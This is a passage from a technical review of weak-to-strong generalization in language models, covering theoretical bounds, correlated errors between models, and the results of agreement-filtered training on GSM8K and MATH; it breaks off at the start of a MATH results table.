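Both effects depend on which examples the student treats as similar. Lang and colleagues give every example x a neighbourhood N(x), which could contain its paraphrases or the examples close to it in the student's internal representation. A student is robust at x if it gives x and its neighbours the same label. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student can't copy the wrong label without getting the neighbours wrong too.

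The expansion condition makes this precise. Take two sets of examples, A and B. The data satisfies (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B with P(U|B) > q also satisfies

P(N(U)|A) > c · P(U|B)

P(U|B) is the share of B that lies in U, and P(N(U)|A) is the share of A that neighbours some member of U. The condition means that any sufficiently large part of B must have neighbours that make up a proportionate part of A, with c setting the proportion. For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labelled examples of one class and A contains the mislabelled ones.

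For example, suppose a teacher calls film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". Of ten positive reviews, eight contain "incredible" and two contain "horrible" because they praise a horrible villain, so the teacher mislabels those two. Suppose each mislabelled review has a different four of the eight correctly labelled reviews as neighbours. Any group of one to four correctly labelled reviews then has at least one of the two mislabelled reviews as a neighbour, and any larger group has both. The share of mislabelled reviews (A) that neighbour the group is therefore never smaller than the group's share of the correctly labelled reviews (B), so expansion holds for every c below 1.

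If a student must give neighbouring reviews the same label, it can copy one of the teacher's two wrong labels only by calling that review and its four neighbours negative. It would then disagree with five of the teacher's ten labels, and copying both wrong labels would raise that to eight. A student that calls all ten reviews positive disagrees with only two, so training to match the teacher favours this student, which is right about all ten.

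For a student that is robust everywhere, Lang and colleagues prove this bound on its true error rate within a class:

true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the teacher's error rate in that class. In the example, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, α is 0.2 and c is close to 1. The bound is about 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, half the teacher's error rate, although the student makes no errors. The theorem also requires α to be below one half and the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. Lang and colleagues extend it to students that treat most neighbours alike, a more realistic requirement.

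Coverage expansion requires the unlabelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The stronger version of the bound also requires them to have a proportionate number of mislabelled neighbours. If c = 1, q = 0 and the student is robust everywhere, the student's error on the unlabelled examples is at most (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α), which is the random-noise formula solved for e. Lang and colleagues also show that Blum and Mitchell's result is a special case of their own.

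They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The teacher compared how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared in a review, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier that used text representations from a pretrained model, SentenceBERT. The student's errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Teacher's error | Measured c | Student's error on labelled reviews | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
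|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and did slightly worse than the teacher on positive reviews, where it was low. The bounds for the labelled reviews, 5% and 37%, correctly separated the two cases. These results come from one dataset with a very simple teacher, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate c, which required the true labels.

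The student's representation matters as much as the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every weak label, including the wrong ones, and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

Agreement filtering fits this framework if the agreed questions count as labelled and the dropped questions as unlabelled. The teacher's error rate is then one minus the purity, so filtering leaves the student fewer errors to correct. But the strong model has already made the remaining errors itself, and it can probably fit them without disturbing its other answers. Correction fails in that situation, so the remaining errors may be harder to remove. Coverage expansion is also less certain for the dropped questions, which tend to be harder and may have few close neighbours among the kept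 ones.

### Limits of refinement methods

Lang and colleagues show that a student can improve on its teacher, but not that it will reach the accuracy it could have had with correct labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether existing methods would get there with unlimited data. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the right answer as the amount of data grows. (This has nothing to do with the "final answer consistency" of Stage I.)

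Somerstep and colleagues study two methods. Weak training fits the strong model to the weak model's answers. Label refinement shows the strong model some of those answers and asks it to produce new ones, as Yang and colleagues do in Stage I.

The analysis assumes that a hidden concept k, such as a style or a way of solving problems, determines how a model answers a query x. Write p for the strong model's present behaviour and q for the behaviour that the trainer wants. The assumptions are:

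- The queries are the same in both cases, and so is the strong model's answer once the concept is fixed: p(y|x, k) = q(y|x, k).
- The concepts occur with different frequencies: p(k|x) ≠ q(k|x). The strong model already has the right concept but doesn't use it often enough.
- The weak model's answers y′ have a bias that the strong model doesn't know about: p(y′|x, k) ≠ q(y′|x, k).
- The learner never observes the concept, and never sees correct answers from the target behaviour.

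Under these assumptions, neither method is consistent. Weak training combines data from the strong model's old behaviour with data from the weak model. Both sources are biased, and combining them doesn't generally cancel the biases. Somerstep and colleagues prove this for a regression setting and argue that the same reasoning applies to a simple model of language.

Refinement fails for a different reason. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from the weak model's answers, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. The frequency with which it then uses concept k is:

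q̂(k|x) = Σ_k′ q(k′|x) · P(k | x, k′)

P(k | x, k′) is the probability that the strong model infers k when the intended concept is k′. If q̂ differs from q, the refined answers generally have the wrong distribution. For example, suppose the strong model is 80% accurate when it solves problems carefully and 30% accurate when it solves them carelessly. The trainer always wants the careful way, but the strong model infers this from the weak examples only 90% of the time. The refined answers are then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% accurate. Refining more questions in the same way would not raise this to 80%.

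Somerstep and colleagues also describe a consistent procedure. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's data and their intended frequencies from the weak model's data, then matches the two sets of concepts and combines them. Each concept must be given the right mathematical form, and the concepts must be distinct enough to match. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

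A simplified version of the procedure was tested on an easier task, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona with weak labels from four smaller models. Training on the weak labels made the model's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The simplified procedure, which clustered GPT-4o-mini's own outputs and trained it on the cluster closest to the weak data, transferred the persona without loss of accuracy.

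These results don't contradict those of Lang and colleagues, because consistency is a strict standard and a method that doesn't meet it can still beat its teacher by a wide margin. For the two-stage method, the analysis covers the solutions that the strong model writes in Stage I, before any filtering. It doesn't cover the agreement filter or the preference training in Stage II, so we don't know whether they remove some of this error or add to it.

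### Overfitting and pre-training

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, but the result of real training also depends on the amount of data and when training stops. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study how a small neural network learns from a weaker one. Their data resembles images made of patches. Some patches contain a signal about the label, and this signal may be easy or hard to learn. One patch contains only noise. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one.

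The weak model can learn the easy signals but does no better than chance on examples that have only hard ones. The strong model can learn both. It can learn the hard signals from examples that contain an easy and a hard signal together, which the weak model labels correctly because of the easy signal. Oh and colleagues' proof requires these examples to make up a large enough share of the data.

With relatively little data, the strong model eventually fits all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, partly by memorizing noise. If the dataset is not too small, accuracy on new examples is still close to the best possible. Below a certain size, memorization dominates and accuracy falls. With abundant data, the strong model reaches almost perfect accuracy on new examples early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the weak labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, training the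 strong model until it fitted every label brought its error back up to about the weak model's level. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall in a similar way in language models.

This suggests that agreement filtering has a drawback. The filter removes wrong labels, but it also shrinks the dataset, severely on MATH. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because Oh and colleagues' strong model starts from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before training on weak labels.

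*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) includes that earlier learning in its theory. The student, which is the strong model, learns to predict a reward from a list of d numbers that represents a prompt and its response. The reward for a given task depends on one direction in this d-dimensional space. Pre-training has narrowed the strong model's search for that direction to a smaller space with s dimensions. The strong model also generates its own training inputs, almost all of which lie in that smaller space.

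Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model can then find the direction with about s^(3/2) weakly labeled examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, this is about 1,000 examples. Without the knowledge from pre-training, any method would need on the order of d, or 10,000. This supports Burns and colleagues' explanation that weak labels bring out what the student already knows. Pre-training is not always essential, however, since Oh and colleagues' student beats its teacher without it.

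Awano and Suzuki also prove that stopping training at the right point largely preserves the strong model's knowledge of other tasks, provided those tasks occupy enough of its network. They regard this as a theoretical reason for stopping early. However, there is a limit to how low an error they can guarantee on the target task. This limit depends partly on the weak model's error, and training on more weak labels does not lower it.

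## How often different models make the same mistake

Agreement filtering depends on two models seldom giving the same answer when both are wrong. The probability that they do is m in the purity formula. Several groups have estimated m, or something close to it, by comparing existing models on questions with known answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, runs one leaderboard, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

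| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average pair | Same wrong option if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

Values of m this high would make agreement filtering harmful with a poor teacher. In the earlier example, the weak model has 25% accuracy and the strong model has 56%. If we again assume that one model's success on a question is unrelated to the other's, purity is about 41% at the Helm rate and 50% at the Hugging Face rate, both below the strong model's overall accuracy. For agreement to help, the weak model's accuracy would have to exceed 37.5% at the Helm rate and 30% at the Hugging Face rate.

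The averages probably overstate m for a weak teacher, because more accurate models share more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression that accounted for which company made each model. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate of shared wrong answers was 13.5 percentage points higher. On Hugging Face, it was 5 points higher. Accuracy was also associated with shared error in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. A better teacher therefore helps the filter because it is right more often, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match the student's.

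Part of this pattern may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth and more capable models may tend to choose those.

They also scored models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, which is the comparison the agreement filter makes. The judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

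### Panels and majority votes

Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted.

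Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to correlated errors. Unequal accuracy probably contributed too, since individual scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905 and every vote counted equally. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested all 455 groups of three models from a pool of 15. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member.

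Some of the shared failures on Colombian law had causes other than misconceptions. Models tended to avoid options such as "none of the above". Some questions referred to a document missing from the prompt, one concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Agreement between models can't reveal that a question is defective or lacks the information needed to answer it.

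*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the cost of correlated errors as a number of independent votes. Nine models judged about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If two models' errors were equally correlated, their votes would count as about 1.4 independent votes.

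### Similarity between teacher and student

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity between two models affects weak-to-strong training. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues' measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

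CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to its own stated probabilities. For one question with options o₁ to o_n, this probability is the sum of p₁(o_i) · p₂(o_i) over the options, and c_obs is its average over all questions.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then:

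c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

For example, suppose both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average and each question has four options. Then c_exp = 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

CAPA rises when models choose the same wrong options, and also when they merely fail on the same questions. It therefore mixes shared misconceptions with shared difficulty, which affect purity differently.

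Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that direct copying within a company could not explain the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

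For the training experiment, Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of one to three billion parameters with three strong models of seven to nine billion. They measured how similar the two models in each pair were, then put the pair through weak-to-strong training with the confidence loss on 15 of Burns and colleagues' language tasks. Afterward, they recorded how much the strong model had improved.

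Students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Most of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a teacher that is much more accurate than the untrained student both differs more from it and can improve it more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). They note that this doesn't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar without harming its abilities.

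The average accuracies suggest that a weak teacher contributes some knowledge of its own:

| Model or combination | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the student trained on correct answers gets right | 89.2% |

The last row is higher than the usual strong ceiling because the teacher correctly answers some questions that the strong model misses even after training on correct answers. On those questions, the strong model trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the teacher passed on, although some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model can make different mistakes. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the strong model trained on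 correct answers got right, the strong model trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. This supports Burns and colleagues' view that weak labels bring out ability the strong model already has.

Stage I of agreement filtering drops every question that the weak teacher gets right and the strong student gets wrong, so the student never trains on the answers it most needs from the teacher. When the two models are less alike, the answers they agree on are more reliable, but the filter also discards more of the teacher's useful knowledge.

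### False claims that two models both accept

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, the rate at which two models accept the same false claim, for 15 open-weight models from five families. The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets:

- Geometry of Truth contains simple factual statements.
- TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.
- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.
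- RTE asks whether one text implies another.
- IMDB asks whether a film review is positive.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and took the probability it gave to answering "Yes." They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

Many models answer "Yes" too readily, which inflates false agreement. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, two models' text answers agreed in accepting 30.2% of the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the cut-off until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. This left false agreement at 13.3% for text answers, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. Independent errors would have produced 9.3% for the text answers, so correlation added only 4 percentage points. The probes had less false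 agreement because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

At matched rates, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted in their text answers were false on RTE, BoolQ and IMDB. On Geometry of Truth, less than 3% were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no correct answers. It pairs each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both models about each claim separately. One pair consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

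For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

The check misses the other 4 pairs if the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. The verdicts are consistent with each other, so they look the same as two correct verdicts. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair leaves every verdict unchanged. At matched rates, the floor detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the text answers, depending on the dataset.

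The kiwi problem would probably produce a shared flip, because two models that both subtract the small kiwis would accept the claim that the total is 185 and reject any other total. The check is best at catching models that answer "Yes" indiscriminately, but a filter for mathematical answers mainly needs to catch models that share the same faulty reasoning. The guarantee also fails if a pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

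Agreed claims can also be ranked by confidence. Gorbett and colleagues scored each claim using whichever of the two probes was closer to its decision boundary. Among the least confident 10% of agreed claims, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. This method needs correct answers to train the probes, but no further labels for the claims being ranked.

### Pairing models from different families

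Choosing a teacher from a different developer reduces shared mistakes only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added 2.2 points. Chen found that the correlation between models' errors on a mixture of mostly easier tests was 0.528 within families and 0.459 across them. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380.

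Gorbett and colleagues checked whether lower correlation leads to less false agreement. They made this comparison with probes, using two methods of fitting them:

| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

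Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest follows from the models' error rates. A reduction in correlation of this size therefore lowers false agreement by about one percentage point, while the rate of false agreement for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

The comparison was biased against mixed pairs because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. After Gorbett and colleagues removed them, mixed pairs still had lower error correlation. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes. The gain with mass-mean probes was no longer statistically significant among pairs of similar size.

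Manrique and colleagues likewise found that models clustered by capability rather than by company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their measure counted agreement on correct answers, which would group accurate models together even if their errors were unrelated.

There is therefore little reason to choose a less accurate teacher just because it comes from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared error for the specific pair of models, on data similar to what they will face.

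### Fixed options and open answers

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions or true-or-false claims, which have few possible wrong answers. Two models may also favour the same position in the list of options. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that some answers depended on position.

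Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time. Their individual preferences for certain letters predicted only 27% to 38%, so answer position does not fully explain the agreement. However, each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong, and one of the three results was not statistically significant.

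Wrong answers generally coincide less often in open-ended mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had a panel of models from different families solve each problem once and recorded how often all of them gave the same wrong answer:

| Test | Answer format | Panel's most common answer was wrong | All models gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 4.4% | 0.4% |
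| OlympiadBench | Open | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Open | 30.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Open | 56.7% | 0% |
| GPQA | Four options | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 54.2% | 14.3% |

The panel often failed on the AIME competition problems but never unanimously gave the same wrong answer, although each AIME test has only 30 problems. MMLU-Pro had by far the most unanimous errors. Multiple-choice benchmarks did not always have more than free-response ones, however, since OlympiadBench had slightly more than GPQA. On GSM8K, about half of the panel's few mistakes were unanimous, perhaps because the problems that strong models still miss are misleading or have faulty answer keys. Two models will agree on a wrong answer more often than a whole panel will, so these figures underestimate how often a two-model filter would keep a wrong answer.

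Asking for open answers instead of offering options makes wrong answers less likely to match, but it also makes it more likely that both models are wrong. Chen gave the same 79 GPQA questions to a large pool of models in both formats. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from 0 with options to 10 without them, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Chen counted only whether models failed together, not whether their wrong answers matched, so the experiment does not show which effect on purity is larger.

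The format also matters for Stage II, which accepts an answer that one model gives in at least six of ten attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers from the same model match. The rate was 59% to 77% on multiple-choice tests and 10% to 59% on open-ended mathematics. The study used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and turning reasoning on raised the rate in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, but it made agreement among a model's answers a less reliable way to detect the errors that remained.

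None of these experiments measured m on open-ended mathematics for the kind of pair that Stage I uses. Liu's panel consisted of strong models, and Goel and colleagues tested weak teachers and strong students on multiple-choice questions. A weak teacher may make many simple mistakes that a strong model would not repeat, which would make m lower than most of these figures suggest.

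## The original experiments on mathematics and science questions

Yang and colleagues tested the two-stage method in 2024 on GSM8K and MATH. The strong model was Llama2-70b, and the weak models were Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, from three families. A later experiment used two Llama3 models and OlympicArena, a harder set of science and mathematics questions.

Yang and colleagues split GSM8K's 7,473 training problems equally between the weak model and the strong one, then added similar problems from another project, Abel, to bring each half to 7,000. In the results below, each model answers every test question once, at temperature 0.

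### Results on GSM8K

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Llama2-7b as teacher | Gemma-2b as teacher | Mistral-7b as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 33.81 | 25.17 | 59.51 |
| Full weak fine-tuning | 42.38 | 29.04 | 61.33 |
| In-context learning only | 59.06 | 56.48 | 61.56 |
| Best Stage I model | 63.76 | 60.12 | 68.39 |
| Hybrid model passed to Stage II | 62.62 | 56.03 | 68.39 |
| After Stage II with DPO | 66.19 | 64.52 | 70.96 |
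| After Stage II with ORPO | 68.16 | 63.91 | 72.18 |
| Strong ceiling | 71.95 | 71.95 | 71.95 |

Gemma-2b answered only 25.17% of the test problems correctly, but the student it taught finished with an accuracy of 64.52%. Full weak fine-tuning with the same teacher reached only 29.04%. Yang and colleagues report a PGR of 75.71% for the best Stage I model in this column, but its accuracy of 60.12% gives (60.12 − 25.17) / (71.95 − 25.17) = 74.71%, so the published figure probably contains a wrong digit.

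Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be chance. The best result with Mistral-7b, for example, is above the strong ceiling by only three questions out of 1,319. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models that had answered the same questions and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of them and N is the number of questions. This is about 1.4 percentage points for most of the GSM8K scores and 1.6 for the MATH scores below. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when a difference is at least about twice that size. The formula may overstate the noise for closely related models, but it leaves out the variation between training runs, and Yang and colleagues report one score per model.

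### What in-context learning achieved alone

Full weak fine-tuning is a poor baseline for judging the method, because Llama2-70b did far better without any training, scoring 56.48% with four of Gemma-2b's unchecked solutions in its prompt. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a score of 56.8% for the same model with eight examples in its prompt. Examples from a very inaccurate teacher seem to have worked about as well as ordinary ones, probably because they mainly show the model what kind of answer to write.

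The best Stage I model taught by Gemma-2b beat full weak fine-tuning by 31.08 points but beat in-context learning by only 3.64. The gains over in-context learning were 4.70 points with Llama2-7b as the teacher and 6.83 with Mistral-7b. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the hybrid model that went on to Stage II scored 56.03%, compared with 56.48% for in-context learning.

The choice of examples mattered more than the training in Stage I. When Yang and colleagues carefully selected four other examples, the score for in-context learning with Gemma-2b's solutions rose from 56.48% to 64.06%, almost matching the complete two-stage method. Filtering the new solutions by agreement and training on them added another 0.69 points. Selecting examples is not a practical substitute for the method, because Yang and colleagues leave open how to find good ones without correct answers.

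### What filtering added

To measure the effect of the filter, Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b on three versions of each set of solutions: all of them, those that passed the agreement test, and those that an answer key showed to be correct. The last version is impossible in a real weak-to-strong setting and serves only as a comparison. These are the GSM8K scores after one round:

| Teacher | Weak solutions: all | Weak solutions: agreed | Weak solutions: correct | Own solutions: all | Own solutions: agreed | Own solutions: correct |
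|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 42.38 | 53.68 | 54.21 | 59.14 | 61.71 | 64.29 |
| Gemma-2b | 29.04 | 42.91 | 46.40 | 58.61 | 59.21 | 63.86 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.33 | 65.96 | 67.55 | 62.32 | 65.43 | 66.64 |

Filtering greatly improved training on the weak model's solutions, adding 13.87 points with Gemma-2b, four fifths of what the answer key added. For the strong model's own solutions, filtering added only 0.60 points with Gemma-2b, which is well within the noise, and about 3 points with the other two teachers.

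This contrast has two likely reasons. Most of Gemma-2b's solutions are wrong, so training on the unfiltered set introduces many mistakes that the strong model would not otherwise make. The wrong answers among the strong model's own solutions are mistakes it already makes, so training on them does less damage. The answer key also keeps many more of the strong model's solutions than the filter does, because it keeps every question the strong model solves, which is more than half the questions, while the filter drops those that Gemma-2b gets wrong. The remaining gap of 4.65 points could therefore come from the lost questions as much as from errors among the kept ones.

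The two agreed sets have the same questions and final answers. Yet with Gemma-2b as the weak model, the strong model scored 16.30 points higher after training on its own solutions than after training on the weak model's. The difference was 8.03 points with Llama2-7b and disappeared with Mistral-7b. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself.

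Training on a poor teacher's solutions can also weaken some of the abilities that prompting brings out. Training on Gemma-2b's solutions gave 46.40%, ten points below in-context learning, even when every final answer was correct. Leaving out the written steps does not solve the problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an experiment with DeepSeek models in which students trained on final answers alone did worse than their teachers. On GSM8K, these students reached 13.64%, compared with 75.2% when the training data included the reasoning.

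The optional second round of Stage I raised the scores of all three student models with both Llama2-7b and Gemma-2b, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Several of these gains are within the noise, but their direction is consistent. Yang and colleagues measured the purity of only the first round's data, so it is unclear whether the extra questions came with more errors.

### What the preference pairs added

Stage II produced clearer gains over its starting point. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.57 points for Llama2-7b, 8.49 for Gemma-2b and 2.57 for Mistral-7b. Gemma-2b started Stage II from the hybrid model, which was less accurate than the own-solution model, so its gain over the best Stage I model was smaller, at 4.40 points.

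The hybrid model started with lower accuracy than the own-solution model, but its answers were more varied and more often included a correct one. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, at least one of its ten sampled answers was correct on 85.14% of the test questions, compared with 80.14% for the own-solution model. With Llama2-7b, the hybrid model's ten attempts were nearly identical on only 8% of the questions, compared with 37% for the own-solution model. Preference training seems to have made the correct solutions among the hybrid model's attempts more likely to come first.

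Yang and colleagues also tested whether the pairs had to include the weak model's solutions. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, they took both responses in each pair from the strong model. The chosen response ended in the strong model's majority answer, and the rejected one didn't. DPO on these pairs gave 62.40%, slightly below the starting score of 62.62%. Pairs that included the weak model's solutions gave 66.19%. The 3.79-point difference is nearly three times the standard error, so the weak model's solutions probably helped in this setting.

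They are not always necessary, though. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* reports that Llama-3 8B improved from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K by learning from pairs of its own answers, nearly matching the 64.29% reached when an answer key selected the pairs. That experiment differed in that it began with a model that had not yet trained on the task, gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in votes, added a loss term that made the chosen solution more likely, and trained on new problems that a model had written. Any of these differences could explain why the model's own answers were enough there.

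### How many of the agreed answers were correct

Yang and colleagues used the withheld answers to measure the purity of the agreed sets. They also asked GPT-4o to check up to 1,000 solutions from each set and count as correct only those without an error in any step.

| Dataset and teacher | Correct final answers (purity) | Weak solutions with all steps correct | Own solutions with all steps correct |
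|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 89.82% | 72.50% | 76.50% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 87.97% | 73.10% | 73.80% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 92.38% | 80.10% | 77.90% |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 46.11% | 32.04% | 39.22% |

On GSM8K, agreement was a good sign of a correct answer even with a very poor teacher. But if GPT-4o's judgments were reliable, between 12% and 17% of the kept solutions reached the correct answer through at least one faulty step. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation. In early experiments they also tried to supervise the individual steps, but the steps contained so many errors that this helped little.

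When Gemma-2b was the weak model, 73.1% of its solutions and 73.8% of the strong model's own were free of errors, so the step-level scores don't explain why the strong model learned so much more from its own solutions.

For Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b on MATH, the published purity figures describe sets to which Yang and colleagues had added questions that failed the agreement test. The purity of the agreed questions alone can still be estimated. Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 training questions. The filter kept 448 questions, and the researchers added 552 of the other 5,552 at random. Among these 1,000 questions, 304 of Gemma-2b's answers were correct. If x of the 448 agreed answers were correct, then:

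x + (552 / 5,552) × (644 − x) ≈ 304

This gives x ≈ 266, a purity of about 59%. The same calculation for Mistral-7b gives about 365 correct answers out of 584, or 63%. Purity on MATH rose with the teacher's accuracy but stayed far below purity on GSM8K.

These counts also give an estimate of m, the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong, for the kind of pair that Stage I uses. With Gemma-2b, about 182 of the agreed answers were wrong. The strong model's score on the same 1,000 questions implies that it solved about 795 of the 6,000, so both models failed on roughly 4,830. That makes m about 3.8% for Gemma-2b, compared with about 4.7% for Mistral-7b. On GSM8K, m is again highest for the best teacher, Mistral-7b. The purity formula gives 13 to 19% for Mistral-7b, 8 to 9% for Llama2-7b and 6 to 8% for Gemma-2b, depending on how often both models solve the same questions.

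All of these rates are much lower than the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests. Purity on MATH was still low because both models failed on about four fifths of the questions, so even a small chance of giving the same wrong answer produced nearly as many wrong agreements as correct ones.

### Results on MATH

| MATH accuracy (%) | Llama2-7b as teacher | Gemma-2b as teacher | Mistral-7b as teacher |
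|---|---|---|---|
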